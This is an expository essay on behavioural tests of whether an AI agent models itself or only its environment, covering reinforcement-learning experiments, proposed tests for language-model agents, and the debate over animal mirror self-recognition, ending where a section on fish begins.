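# Behavioral tests of whether an AI agent models itself or only its environment

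## Two kinds of model that can produce the same behavior

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a rat in a maze, a robot arm, or a program that plays a video game. An agent that keeps choosing the right action presumably knows something about its situation. It might know only what follows each action in each situation, or it might also know something about itself, such as where its body is, what it can do, or what it tends to do. When both kinds of knowledge lead to the same actions, as they often do, an observer who only watches the agent succeed cannot tell which kind it has.

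### The loop, and three definitions

*Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games* (Bellemare, Veness and Bowling, 2012) describes how an agent and its environment interact in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward. The agent selects an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent selects again. The agent can base its choices only on the history, which is the sequence of actions and responses so far.

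An *environment model* is a representation that predicts what the agent will observe next from its past observations and the action it takes. AI researchers usually call something close to this a "world model". *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, notes that in computer vision the term often means a generator of video or 3D scenes, but its own core definition is a model that takes the current state and an action and outputs the next state.

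A *self-model* is a representation of the agent's own body, location, states or dispositions that the agent keeps separate from its representation of the rest of the world and uses to make predictions or choices. So a serial number stored in a robot's memory is not part of a self-model if none of the robot's predictions or choices depend on it.

*Contingency* is a regular dependence of an observed event on the agent's own action. For video games, Bellemare and colleagues define a pixel as contingent at a given moment if at least two of the available actions would give it different colors on the next screen.

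An agent's competence is decent evidence that it models its environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that an agent cannot learn a sufficiently capable policy (a rule for choosing actions) without learning how its environment works, and recovers the environment's dynamics from the policy itself. We can't similarly infer a self-model from competence, as a small game will show.

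### Two tokens on a grid

Take a grid of 5 by 5 cells with two tokens on it, A and B, alike in shape and color. Four keys (up, down, left, right) move one of the tokens by one cell. A token that leaves at one edge comes back at the opposite edge, so every press moves something. The other token stays put for now. The player is a program, and its goal is to bring the two tokens onto the same cell, from starting positions that change from game to game. It receives each screen as two positions, A's first and B's second. (From a bare picture of two identical tokens it could not tell which was which without remembering earlier screens.)

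A table program plays by storing the next screen for every combination of screen and key. With 25 positions for A, 25 for B and 4 keys, it needs 25 × 25 × 4 = 2,500 entries. A rule program instead stores a rule, "my token moves one cell in the direction of the key", and one fact, "I am token A". While the keys move A, the two programs predict the same screens. If they also plan in the same way, they press the same keys, and an observer can't tell them apart from the record of play.

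Control now passes to token B without any announcement. When either program presses a key that should move A toward B, A stays still and B moves away. All 2,500 entries in the table program have A moving and B staying still, so all of them are now false. If the program learns entry by entry, it needs at least 2,500 presses to fix the table, since each press corrects one entry. The rule program replaces "A" with "B" and keeps its rule, which is still correct.

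Finding the right token takes a little longer when the other one moves too. Suppose the other token steps in one of the four directions at random at every press. It matches the key by chance one time in four, so the probability that it matches n presses in a row is (1/4)^n, which is 1 in 64 for three presses and 1 in 1,024 for five. A single mismatch rules it out, and the first mismatch takes 4/3 presses on average. Adding look-alikes that also move at random does little to hide the right token. Of twenty, on average about 0.3 match all of the first three presses, and 0.02 match all of the first five.

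These numbers depend on the other token being random. A token that copies the key nine times in ten matches three presses in a row with probability 0.73, and no amount of observation can rule out a token that copies it every time. Working out which candidate is under one's own control is called *self-location*. *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023) presents games in which players must pick themselves out of a set of candidates to play well. The paper starts from the proposal that a self, in computational terms, is a representation of one's body at a particular time and place, recognized as the agent.

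### The hidden-variable objection

The rule program does not clearly have a self-model that the table program lacks, because the fact "I am token A" can be reworded as "the keys move token A". Everything the rule program did follows just as well from the second wording, which contains no "I". The second wording describes a hidden variable, meaning something an agent cannot observe directly and has to infer from what it does observe, such as whether a door is locked.

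The objection is stronger if the table program has the same variable. Its table would then store the next screen for every combination of screen, key and which of the two tokens the keys move, or 5,000 entries in all. Once these are filled in, the program adapts to the handover as quickly as the rule program does. When it detects that B has moved, it switches to the other half of the table and keeps playing. But doubling the size of a table surely doesn't give a program a self. The handover revealed whether the program stored this one variable separately, but not that the variable was about the program.

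Bellemare and colleagues, for example, built a system that locates the player's character on the screen in Atari games. They trained a predictor of contingent pixels, which are those the player's actions affect, and fed its output to a Bayes filter, a standard method that assigns a probability to every possible position and updates it as evidence arrives. The filter starts with all positions equally likely, assumes that the character moves smoothly, and treats contingent pixels as more probable near the character than far from it. It works well enough to supply useful features to a learning program. This is self-location, but the same method could track a boat if it were given radar data instead.

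Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, formally distinguish three things that an agent, or a scientist, might model. The environment channel takes actions as given and predicts observations. The agent channel takes observations as given and predicts the agent's actions. The joint process is the actual stream of actions and observations that the two produce together. A state that is enough to predict observations may not be enough to predict the agent's own actions. In this scheme, "the keys move token A" belongs wholly to the environment channel, because the program can use it to predict what will happen if it presses left, but not whether it will press left.

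The three models can differ without limit in size. In an example from Baltieri and colleagues, the environment holds a hidden bit. One action resets the bit to a fair coin toss, the other leaves it alone, and every observation is a noisy reading of it. A full environment model needs infinitely many states, because an agent could leave the bit alone indefinitely and keep gathering evidence about it. The controller in the example has three memory states and never leaves the bit alone more than twice in a row. A finite model can predict its actions, and five states are enough to model the joint process. A program can therefore predict its own stream of experience with a very small model, without having a full model of its surroundings, because it never does most of the things it could do.

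Hohwy and Michael, in *Why should any body have a self?*, reach the objector's starting point by a different route. They treat the brain as a device for reducing errors in its predictions of sensory input. Suppose a light keeps vanishing for an instant. Something may be passing in front of it, or the perceiver may be blinking. If blinking explains the input better, the brain represents a part of its own body, using the same kind of inference it would use to represent a hand waving in front of the light. Hohwy and Michael describe body and self as "just some among other inferred causes" of sensory input.

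The objection is right about how the model is built, since an agent is part of the world and a complete model of the world would have to include it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are smaller than the environment they live in, adds that no agent can hold a fully detailed model of itself, because the model would have to be as big as the agent. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026), a proposal for evaluating agents built on language models, lists the agent's capabilities and limits as part of its world model, along with how the environment works and what the tools do. A self-model can therefore be part of a world model and still count as a self-model. The question is what a variable has to do, besides predicting the next screen, to count as one.

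### What would make the variable a self-model

One test is whether the program uses the same stored fact in unrelated tasks. Suppose it also plays a second game on the same grid, in which a hunter chases whichever token the keys move. Midway through the first game, control passes from A to B, and once the program has noticed, the second game starts immediately. If its first key press moves B away from the hunter, it uses a single stored fact for both games. If it first tries to save A, it keeps a separate variable for each game. Khvatov (2026), in *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation*, asks for similar evidence from animals. He counts as self-representation only cases in which the animal's own bodily or agentive properties work as variables in the control of action. He denies that adaptive behavior alone is enough, and he gives most weight to success on the first trials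 and transfer to new arrangements.

However, transfer alone does not answer the objection, because it shows that a variable is general without showing that it is about the program. A program can also carry a fact about its environment, such as "the red door is locked", from one game to another.

A link to the agent's own limits and dispositions supports more predictions. Suppose that token B moves two cells at a time, and that the program predicts badly whenever the tokens are adjacent because it has seen few such screens. After the handover, it should expect steps of two cells, since step size is a property of the token. It should also still expect to predict badly when the tokens are adjacent, since that is a property of the program, which has not changed. "The keys move token B" doesn't cover this second expectation, so the program must represent it some other way.

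*Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent with a separate self-model, placed in a simulated room with a few objects. One neural network, the world-model, learns how the agent's actions relate to what it sees. A second network, the self-model, takes the current view and a proposed action and estimates how wrong the world-model will be over the next several steps. The agent favors actions for which it expects large errors, so it seeks out what it has not yet learned to predict, first its own movement and then objects. The designers built in the self-model, so the experiment is not evidence that agents acquire one unprompted, but it is a clear example of a variable about the agent. Because both networks learn at the same time, the expected error for the same scene should fall as the world-model improves, whereas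 a record of which scenes are difficult would not change.

Hohwy and Michael go further and identify the self with hidden causes inside the organism, arranged from fast bodily movements up to lasting traits. For example, a person who keeps leaving parties early may put it down to growing introversion or to a decline in the parties. If they conclude that it is introversion, they have inferred a slow, deeply hidden internal cause that affects their behavior in many different situations. Hohwy and Michael also hold that the part of the model representing these causes is special because it is, in a sense, a model of itself. The person's conclusion about their habits affects what they do next, and so becomes one of the causes it describes. Similarly, a program that stores "I usually go round by the left" may well be more likely to go left as a result, but storing "the keys move token A" does not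 make the keys move token A.

Finally, a test can check whether the agent distinguishes itself from a matched other. A second player of the same kind controls token B with its own four keys, and the program sees both streams of key presses. Because both tokens now answer to keys, "the token that answers to the keys" no longer picks one out, and the program has to know which presses are its own. Human subjects do a version of this task in *Naturalizing Sense of Agency with a Hierarchical Event-Control Approach*, using a joystick to make one "wolf" chase a "sheep" among similar-looking wolves controlled by a computer. The study proposes that telling one's own actions from those of others is the core of what people call the self.

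A program can also pass this test without the representation the test is meant to require. Most programs receive their own key presses through a dedicated input, which already identifies those key presses as their own. To prevent this, the tester has to show both streams on the screen in the same format, so that the program can recognize its own only by comparing them with what it has just chosen.

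None of the three is decisive alone, and any of them can be described as one more variable, but that description becomes harder to defend with each one. A variable meets the definition of a self-model if it serves many tasks, represents the agent's own limits and habits, stays with the agent when it changes bodies, and distinguishes the agent from an equally visible double. It can still be called a hidden variable, but it is a hidden variable about the agent, and experiments are needed to determine whether a given agent has one.

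### Four abilities that tests run together

Much of the confusion in the field comes from researchers using tests that require several abilities at once, then crediting the agent with "self-awareness" in general. One example is *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in which Choi, Guo and colleagues trained a network to guess which action an agent had taken between two successive frames of a game. To guess well, the network has to attend to whatever the action changed, which is usually the player's character. They took the place of strongest attention as the agent's location and rewarded the agent for reaching places it had seldom visited. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very rare, the best average score rose from 13 to 6,635. This is strong evidence that finding the controllable part of the screen helps a program explore. But Choi and colleagues also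 present contingency awareness as self-localization, and self-localization as a form of self-awareness, and those steps need separate support.

*Detecting contingency* means noticing that some event depends on one's action, which is different from finding one's body. In the Atari games, the contingent pixels include bullets and missiles that have already left the character. In the middle of a jump in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the keys have no effect, but the character is still the player's. The two differ even in the token game. When the other token is well away, the contingent cells under the pixel definition are the four neighbors of the token that the keys move. They don't include the cell the token occupies, because that cell empties whichever key the program presses.

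*Locating oneself* takes a further inference, from the ring of four cells to the token in the middle. *Ego-Foresight* (2024), which is about robots and programs that learn to separate themselves from their surroundings, cites an earlier argument that an agent must be able to answer "Am I generating those effects in the world?" before it can answer "Is this my body?" This order seems sensible as a rule of learning, but it has exceptions. For example, one can simply tell a program that it is token A. Mirror self-recognition, in which a subject treats a reflection as information about its own body, draws on both abilities and on others.

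*Predicting one's own behavior* concerns the agent channel. To predict where it will be three presses from now, the rule program needs information about its own habits, such as whether it closes the horizontal or the vertical gap first, as well as which token is its own. It may locate itself perfectly and still lack the information about its habits. Even if it predicts correctly, a spectator who has seen enough of its games might do equally well, so later tests look for privileged access, which is information an agent has about itself that such a spectator cannot get.

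*Reporting one's own internal state* is a separate ability. Suppose the program starts with even odds on A and B, and the token it doesn't control moves at random. The odds stay even as long as both tokens follow the keys, and jump to certainty the first time one doesn't. A program that reports its state accurately will print "undecided" up to that press and "certain" afterwards. Another program might use the same odds to choose its keys but be unable to report them, and a third might print "certain" every time because it learned to produce confident statements.

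Real systems show such gaps. *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) gave vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, control of a simulated body and told them to go to the cube that matched its color, which they could learn only from a mirror. When the instructions also contained a false statement about the color, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash named the body's true color at some point in 95 percent of the episodes but chose the right cube in only 33 percent. A model can evidently state a fact about itself without acting on it. Upreti and colleagues describe a related gap in language-model agents, which may have usable signals of their own reliability and still not use them to guide their actions. Khvatov's policy of crediting a subject only with the component that a test targets, and not with the whole family, is therefore sensible.

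No test result on any of the four abilities settles whether an agent is conscious. Each ability is defined by what a system represents and how it uses that representation, and a few hundred lines of code could give the two-token programs all four. Someone who thinks this much self-modeling brings experience with it and someone who thinks no program has experience can both accept every measurement and still disagree.

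## What formal analysis says a separating test must contain

A behavioral test can detect a self-model only if an agent with one would act differently from an agent without one. In an ordinary environment, the next observation depends only on what has happened so far and on the action the agent takes. Two agents that take the same actions therefore get the same results, whatever they represent inside. To separate them, a tester has to build a situation in which knowledge about the agent itself changes which action is best. Formal work on agents offers several ideas for what to include, starting with a way to work out what an agent's action changed.

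### Comparing an action with doing nothing

A fly inside a rotating striped cylinder turns its body to steady itself. When the fly turns by itself in a stationary cylinder, the stripes cross its eyes in much the same way, but it doesn't correct for this. If an experimenter rotates the fly's head by 180 degrees, so that its eyes swap places, the fly begins to spin as soon as it moves by itself. The usual explanation is that the nervous system uses a copy of the motor command to predict the visual change, and reacts only to the difference between the predicted and actual change. Swapping the eyes reverses the actual change, so the prediction has the wrong sign.

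Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, retell this experiment and then take up a problem it leaves open. An agent only ever experiences self-caused and external changes mixed together, so how could it learn to predict its own share? They propose that it compare each action with doing nothing:

δ(a | x) = E[X′(a) | x] − E[X′(∅) | x]

Here x is the current observation, X′(a) is the next observation if the agent takes action a, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and E is the average over chance. Suppose an agent tries to step into the next cell. If the cell is free, acting moves the agent one cell and doing nothing leaves it in place, so the self-caused effect is 1. If something occupies the cell, the effect is 0. The definition also correctly excludes constant forces such as gravity, which pulls on a robot whether or not it acts and so is removed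 by the subtraction. A robot that only learns to predict its movements on flat ground will count gravity's pull as an effect of its own actions.

To estimate the effect, Wilkins and Stathis train one neural network that takes an observation and an action and predicts the change. The change it predicts for doing nothing is the external part, and subtracting that from the change it predicts for the actual action gives the self-caused part. In the Atari game *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a road, this separates the chicken's movement from the cars'. In a 3D scene, it separates the agent's turning from the turning of the platform it stands on, even when the two cancel out on the screen, although the platform's color shows which way it will turn next.

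None of this requires a model of the agent. Training compares the sum of the two parts with the observed change, and that sum is the network's prediction for the action taken. The network therefore learns the same thing an ordinary environment model would, and the subtraction comes afterwards. A spectator with a log of the agent's actions could train the same network and get the same answers. Wilkins and Stathis note that the *Freeway* agent does not recognize its body as a separate thing, because they gave it no capacity to do so. In their pole-balancing task, the speed a cart keeps from the agent's previous push counts as external, because the cart would keep moving if the agent now did nothing.

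*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) shows a related gap inside a small recurrent network that predicts a signal partly changed by its own actions. Ye trained the network to record whether it had acted within the last 50 steps, then used a simple classifier to look for that record in the network's internal state. The classifier found only 12.3 percent of the moments just after an action. When Ye also gave the network a running trace of its recent actions, the figure rose to 56.5 percent. The rise is not very surprising, because the trace contains the answer. Most of the results also come from a single random seed. But the low starting figure suggests that a network can account for its actions in its predictions without keeping a readable record of having acted.

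A separating test still needs the comparison with doing nothing, because the tester has to know what the agent controls. In the two-token game, every key moves something, so the tester would have to add a fifth key that does nothing. But the comparison can't show whether the agent represents itself as the one in control.

### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent because it would choose another price if its customers responded differently. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, since its size would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

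Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

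and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now the experimenter changes q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. The two chances trade places, and a mouse that knows about the change switches to left. Suppose instead that the cheese stays where it was and the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four (p = 0.25). The best choice is again left, because a mouse that aims left will probably slide right.

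The mouse has to be able to find out about the change, so the experimenter applies it on every trial and records the mouse's policy only after the mouse has learned. Further interventions show the mouse's goal. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to the state of the ice, which shows that the mouse's position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The algorithms of Kenton and colleagues can identify which variables are decisions and which are goals from enough such experiments, under fairly strong assumptions (for example, that agents always choose optimally).

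Passing this test doesn't seem to imply a self-model. The mouse never has to compare what it does in different worlds, as the experimenter does. It could keep a running average of the cheese it got after each choice, left or right, and pick the side with the higher average. This mouse would adapt to every change above while storing only how its surroundings respond.

Harder versions of the test require only a better model of the environment. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) summarizes Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its world. The theorem in *General agents contain world models* is also about predicting how the environment evolves.

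Failing the test doesn't show that a self-model is absent, either. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would behave as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most trained reinforcement-learning policies the same way because these don't change after training, so such a policy might represent its own body very well and still fail the test.

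The verdict also depends on how the experimenter describes the system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the algorithm finds an agent only when the causal model includes separate variables for the rules that govern each part, even though the model is essentially the same without them. It also argues that agency should come in degrees.

I think the mouse can nonetheless be turned into a useful test, if the change belongs to the mouse and not to the floor.

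The mouse might slip because the floor is icy or because its own paws are wet. On the training floor, both causes give the same odds and the same best choice. The tester then moves the mouse to a dry, rough floor with the cheese in plain view on the right. If the mouse slipped three times in four before and thinks its paws were the cause, it should still aim left, expecting to slip right. If it thinks the old floor was the cause, it should aim right. A mouse that repeats its old habit would also aim left, so on half the trials the tester puts the cheese on the left, where only the mouse that blames its paws should aim right. A self-model is useful here because a fact about the agent carries over to new surroundings.

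### One's own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a program trained to predict an expert's actions can, when it starts to act for itself, treat its own choices as evidence of what is right, as if the expert had made them. For comparison, a visitor facing two unmarked doors learns something about which is right by seeing a local resident choose one, but learns nothing by picking one at random.

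One of their examples has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent each. An expert who knows which is best plays it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The program learns to predict the expert, and then has to play without knowing which machine is best. It starts by giving each machine a 1/5 probability of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing.

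If the program *conditions* on its action, it treats its choice of machine 3 as evidence, as if the expert had made it. The weight for "machine 3 is best" is then 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the weight for each of the other four is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The probability that machine 3 is best is 0.15 / (0.15 + 4 × 0.075) = 1/3. This probability has risen after a loss, and a second loss on the same machine raises it to 1/2.

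If the program treats its action as an *intervention*, it leaves out the factors 0.6 and 0.1, because it chose the machine without the expert's knowledge. The weights are then 0.25 for machine 3 and 0.75 for each of the others. The probability falls to 1/13 after one loss and to 1/37 after two. In symbols, with θ for the best machine, a for the action and o for the outcome:

- conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
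- intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for twenty rounds, with machine 1 as the best. In one conditioning run, the agent played machine 3 in nineteen of the twenty rounds and won five times. In another, it played mostly machine 2. In all three intervening runs, the agent tried several machines and ended up playing mostly machine 1. Three runs of each version only illustrate the pattern, but the arithmetic explains it.

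Here an agent clearly loses reward because it fails to separate itself from others. The same recorded action supports different conclusions depending on who chose it. The agent needs to know little, though, since a label on each entry in the record, "chosen by me" or "chosen by someone else", is enough. Ordinary reinforcement-learning programs avoid the error without learning anything about themselves, because their designers handle actions separately from observations.

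The distinction is harder to keep in a language model, which receives its own words and the user's words in a single stream. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food program that keeps announcing cheeseburgers despite the customer's corrections, because it treats its own earlier sentences as information about the menu. They add that the error is negligible when the observations already reveal what the expert knows.

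A test built on this idea needs a hidden fact, an expert who knows it, and feedback too weak to reveal it quickly. The tester shows the system the same sequence of actions in the same format, sometimes labeled as its own earlier choices and sometimes as the expert's. A system that keeps track of its own actions should infer the hidden fact only from the expert's choices. To rule out that the system is only responding to the labels, the tester can remove them, so that the system has to remember which choices were its own.

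### Environments that respond to what the agent would do

In every environment so far, the agent's dispositions affect its observations and rewards only through the actions it actually takes. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) removes this limit with *extended environments*. An ordinary environment computes the next observation and reward from the history alone, but an extended environment can also use the agent itself. It can run a copy of the agent in a situation that never arises and base the reward on what the copy does.

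In their "Tempting Button" environment, the agent enters a room on each turn, and a quarter of the rooms contain a button. When there is a button, the agent gets +1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it. When there isn't one, the agent's action has no effect. Instead, the environment gives the copy the history so far, with only the latest observation changed to include a button. The real agent gets −1 if the copy pushes the button and +1 if it does anything else.

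An agent that always pushes averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points per turn, and one that never pushes averages +0.5. An agent that pushes with a fixed probability r averages 0.5 − r. Yet each push earns a point and brings no later penalty that the agent could trace back to it. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps each. Q-learning averaged −0.449, DQN −0.467, A2C −0.498 and PPO −0.242. An agent that decided by coin toss would average zero, which is higher than all four.

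These low scores show that the algorithms did not take their own dispositions into account. A high score would be harder to interpret. An agent could try "always push" for a thousand turns and "never push" for the next thousand, then keep whichever earned more reward. It would settle on never pushing without working out why the rooms without buttons had started giving higher rewards. An agent that can't push at all would score equally well.

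In the January 2022 version of their paper, Alexander and colleagues tried to account for lucky habits by testing agents on 25 extended environments and on the opposite of each, with every reward reversed, so that an agent that ignores its surroundings scores zero. They also tested each agent with a "reality check", which makes the agent compare the past actions in its history with what it would have done, and repeat one fixed action forever if it finds a mismatch.

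| Agent | Average score | With reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Simple rule | 0.757 | 0.715 |
| Q-learning | 0.540 | 0.572 |
| DQN | 0.517 | 0.607 |
| A2C | 0.615 | 0.637 |
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.333 |

The simple rule is to take the first action that has never led to a punishment after the same observation. It involves no reflection, and it got the highest score. Alexander and colleagues attributed this to the simplicity of their environments, and later proposed combining those environments with harder tasks.

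The reality check raised the score of all four learning algorithms, but that doesn't show that they modeled themselves better. One environment rewards the agent for acting as it would have acted if all its past rewards had been zero. Once the agent's real actions differ from those hypothetical ones, the environment's copy of the agent detects a mismatch and repeats one action from then on. The environment then rewards that action, which is easy to learn. The check raises the score by simplifying the agent's hypothetical behavior, which makes the environment easier to predict.

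A mathematical result in the paper is a sharper example of the same point. One agent always does *a*. Another does the same, except that it would do *b* if it had already done *b* once. The second agent never does *b* a first time, so the two behave identically in every ordinary environment. An extended environment can still simulate how each agent would act after having done *b*, and reward only the first agent. The scores differ because the agents have different dispositions, though neither agent needs to know anything about its own.

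A better test would change the disposition and observe the agent before it can learn from new rewards. Suppose an agent has learned never to push buttons, and the tester then retrains it, outside the game, to push them. Back in the game, it can give up a few points to skip a room without a button. An agent that represents its own dispositions, and has noticed that this one has changed, should start doing so immediately, whereas an agent that has only learned which rooms yield high rewards should first have to lose some points.

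### Giving the same event to the agent or to a matched other

*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (Yoshizawa and Kanai, 2026) proposes tests for language-model agents that keep memories between sessions. In the most specific test, the tester attributes the same event or commitment either to the agent or to a matched other, and keeps all other memories and goals the same.

For example, an agent that approves payments might have a record of a promise to check every invoice by hand, which is slow. In one version the agent made the promise, and in the other a second agent with the same job made it. Later a payment request arrives that doesn't mention the promise. If the agent uses the attribution, it should check the invoice by hand only in the first version. Yoshizawa and Kanai contrast this with an account on which the agent has only general abilities, such as planning and pursuing goals. They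 take that account to predict the same choice in both versions.

A language model may respond to "I promised" as it would to an instruction, so the wording of the record could produce the difference on its own. Yoshizawa and Kanai would therefore counterbalance names and pronouns, so that each name refers to the agent in half the runs and to a second agent in the rest. They also expect comparable decisions about the second agent to stay the same. The tester has to choose those decisions carefully, because moving the promise to the second agent gives anyone a good reason to expect that agent to behave differently.

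Even with these controls, an agent could pass because it has learned that people complain when it breaks promises recorded under its name. Another proposed test helps rule this out by placing the agent in new situations where keeping a commitment it formed in earlier interactions puts it at a disadvantage and no current instruction requires it to do so. Removing the commitment from memory should change the agent's choice. Two further tests remove a particular memory or edit the agent's description of itself. The edit should affect which tasks the agent accepts, not only what it reports about itself. Later experiments address self-reports separately.

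Yoshizawa and Kanai propose these tests but report no results. They expect many current language-model agents with memory to pass the basic versions. They recommend reporting each test separately, because a combined score would not show which one an agent had failed.

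## Mirror tests in animals and the dispute over what passing shows

An animal that sees a face with a red spot in a mirror has a reason to touch its own brow only if the face is its own. Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have used this since 1970 to test whether animals recognize themselves. The test with payment agents uses similar reasoning, since a promise calls for action only from the agent that made it. But an animal can't read a name on a record, so it has to work out whose face is in the mirror.

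### The mark test

The American psychologist Gordon Gallup published the original experiment as *Chimpanzees: Self-Recognition* (1970) and described it more fully in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977). Four young, wild-born chimpanzees each spent ten days with a full-length mirror, alone in a small cage in an otherwise empty room. At first they bobbed, called and made threats at the reflection, as they would at a strange chimpanzee. After two or three days they began using the mirror to groom places they could not see directly, pick food from between their teeth, and watch themselves blow bubbles and make faces.

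Gallup thought the chimpanzees had recognized themselves, but he did not expect others to trust his impression. So he anesthetized each one, took the mirror away, and painted the top of one eyebrow ridge and the top half of the opposite ear with red dye. He had tried the dye on his own skin to make sure he could neither feel nor smell it. After the chimpanzees woke up, he counted how often they touched the marked places with no mirror present, then again with the mirror back. The number of touches rose more than 25-fold. Some of the chimpanzees also looked at and sniffed the fingers they had used, although the dye had dried long before. As a control, Gallup anesthetized and marked a few chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They never touched the marks, and they treated the reflection as another chimpanzee.

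Gallup described his result with the chimpanzees as "the first experimental demonstration of a self-concept in a subhuman form", according to *What Do Animals See in a Mirror* in Nautilus. Three species of macaque failed the test after as many as 21 days with a mirror. Gallup later gave one crab-eating macaque more than 2,400 hours over five months, and it failed too. These failures are odd because monkeys do learn to use mirrors for other things, such as turning around to find food or a person they see reflected.

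Researchers now usually look for three phases before they apply a mark. The animal first responds socially to its reflection, often with aggression. It then begins contingency testing, making odd, repeated movements in front of the mirror, apparently to check whether the image does the same. Finally it shows self-directed behavior, using the mirror to inspect its own body.

Suppose a chimpanzee modeled only its environment. After ten days with a mirror, it would have learned that the ape in the glass moves when it moves and never attacks, so it would stop making threats. It could learn to use the mirror to find food, as monkeys do. If a red patch appeared on the ape in the glass, the chimpanzee might stare or reach for the glass. It would have no reason to touch its own eyebrow unless it had already learned by trial and error that doing so affects the patch. To go straight to the eyebrow,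 it has to connect a place in the image with a place on its own body, which requires some representation of its body.

### Passing without a concept of self

Connecting an image with a body may require much less than Gallup supposed. The psychologist Robert Mitchell developed a proposal called kinesthetic-visual matching, in which an animal feels its arm go up and sees an arm go up at the same moment. After enough of these coincidences, it treats the seen body as a map of the felt one, so when it sees a mark on the image's brow, it reaches for the place where it feels its own brow. It doesn't need to know what it looks like or think about itself. The proposal helps explain contingency testing, which quickly produces such coincidences. It also fits training experiments. In 2017 Chang and colleagues reported that rhesus monkeys, which normally fail the mark test, spontaneously showed mirror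 self-recognition after learning to connect positions in a mirror with positions they could feel.

An animal that passes by matching must have a map of its felt body to compare with the image, and it uses that map to guide its hand. It therefore models itself, in the functional sense, as well as its environment. Philosophers disagree about how much more recognition involves. *Mirror self-recognition and self-identification* (Boyle, 2018) argues that recognition doesn't require awareness of one's own mind, but that awareness of one's body is not quite enough, because the animal must be capable of a thought like "that's me". Experimenters can use a still image to separate matching from recognition by appearance, because matching requires an image that moves with the animal.

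Animals can also be trained to pass the mark test. In 1981 Epstein, Lanza and Skinner conditioned pigeons to perform the movements of a successful test, although de Waal (2019) notes in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* that later researchers could not replicate the result. In 2015 Chang and colleagues pointed irritating lasers at the faces of rhesus monkeys that had to look into a mirror, and rewarded them with food for touching the spot. After thousands of trials, the monkeys touched dye marks on their faces. De Waal considers this weak evidence of self-recognition because the monkeys had been trained to touch spots on their faces.

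A trained animal can pass with only an environment model, because it only has to learn that touching a certain place when a spot appears brings food. This rule doesn't depend on whose spot it is. According to de Waal, the trained monkeys touched marks wherever they saw them, including on walls and on other monkeys. It is therefore useful to put the same mark on another animal as a control, and to count only the untrained response to the first mark, as de Waal requires.

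In *Self-recognition in primates*, Heyes (1995), a psychologist then at University College London, offered an explanation of how chimpanzees could pass the test without understanding anything about mirrors. She pointed out that experimenters had always counted touches first without the mirror and then with it, a few hours after giving the anesthetic. Chimpanzees touch their faces a lot when wide awake. If they were still slightly drowsy in the first half hour and less so in the second, they would touch the marks more in the second half hour with or without a mirror. Monkeys touch their faces less often, which could explain why they fail.

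Heyes also found that the effect was much smaller in later studies. Gallup had published only group totals, while other researchers gave individual counts or averages for how often animals touched their marks in half-hour periods without and with a mirror. Two chimpanzees went from no touches to two each. Thirty others averaged 2.5 touches without the mirror and 3.9 with it, with large differences between animals. In a group of eleven, only one touched its marks more when the mirror was there.

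Heyes considered Gallup's control inadequate. The chimpanzees in it had never seen a mirror, and they ignored their marks after waking from the same anesthetic, which ought to count against her argument. But in discussing another experiment, she suggested that chimpanzees touch their own faces less when they are busy reacting to what they take for another animal, as these chimpanzees were.

To fix this, she proposed counting touches to the marked and unmarked eyebrows and ears, both with and without a mirror. Cameras would record the animals with no one in the room to give them cues, and the people scoring the videos would ideally not know which side had the dye. If chimpanzees detect marks in the mirror, they should touch marked places more than unmarked ones when the mirror is there, and this difference should shrink or vanish when it isn't. Drowsiness and excitement would affect both sides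 of the face equally.

Gallup, Povinelli and colleagues (1995), in *Further Reflections on Self-Recognition in Primates*, rejected Heyes's critique, citing the timing of the touches and the way chimpanzees respond to marks they can see directly. Povinelli, Gallup and colleagues (1997), in *Chimpanzees recognize themselves in mirrors*, reported new data that contradicted her main predictions. De Waal adds that chimpanzees use the reflections in his sunglasses to inspect the insides of their mouths. Heyes had asked for counts, not anecdotes, but it is hard to see how leftover anesthetic would cause this behavior. Her design is still the right one, and fish researchers have since come closest to using it.

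### A fish that scrapes its throat

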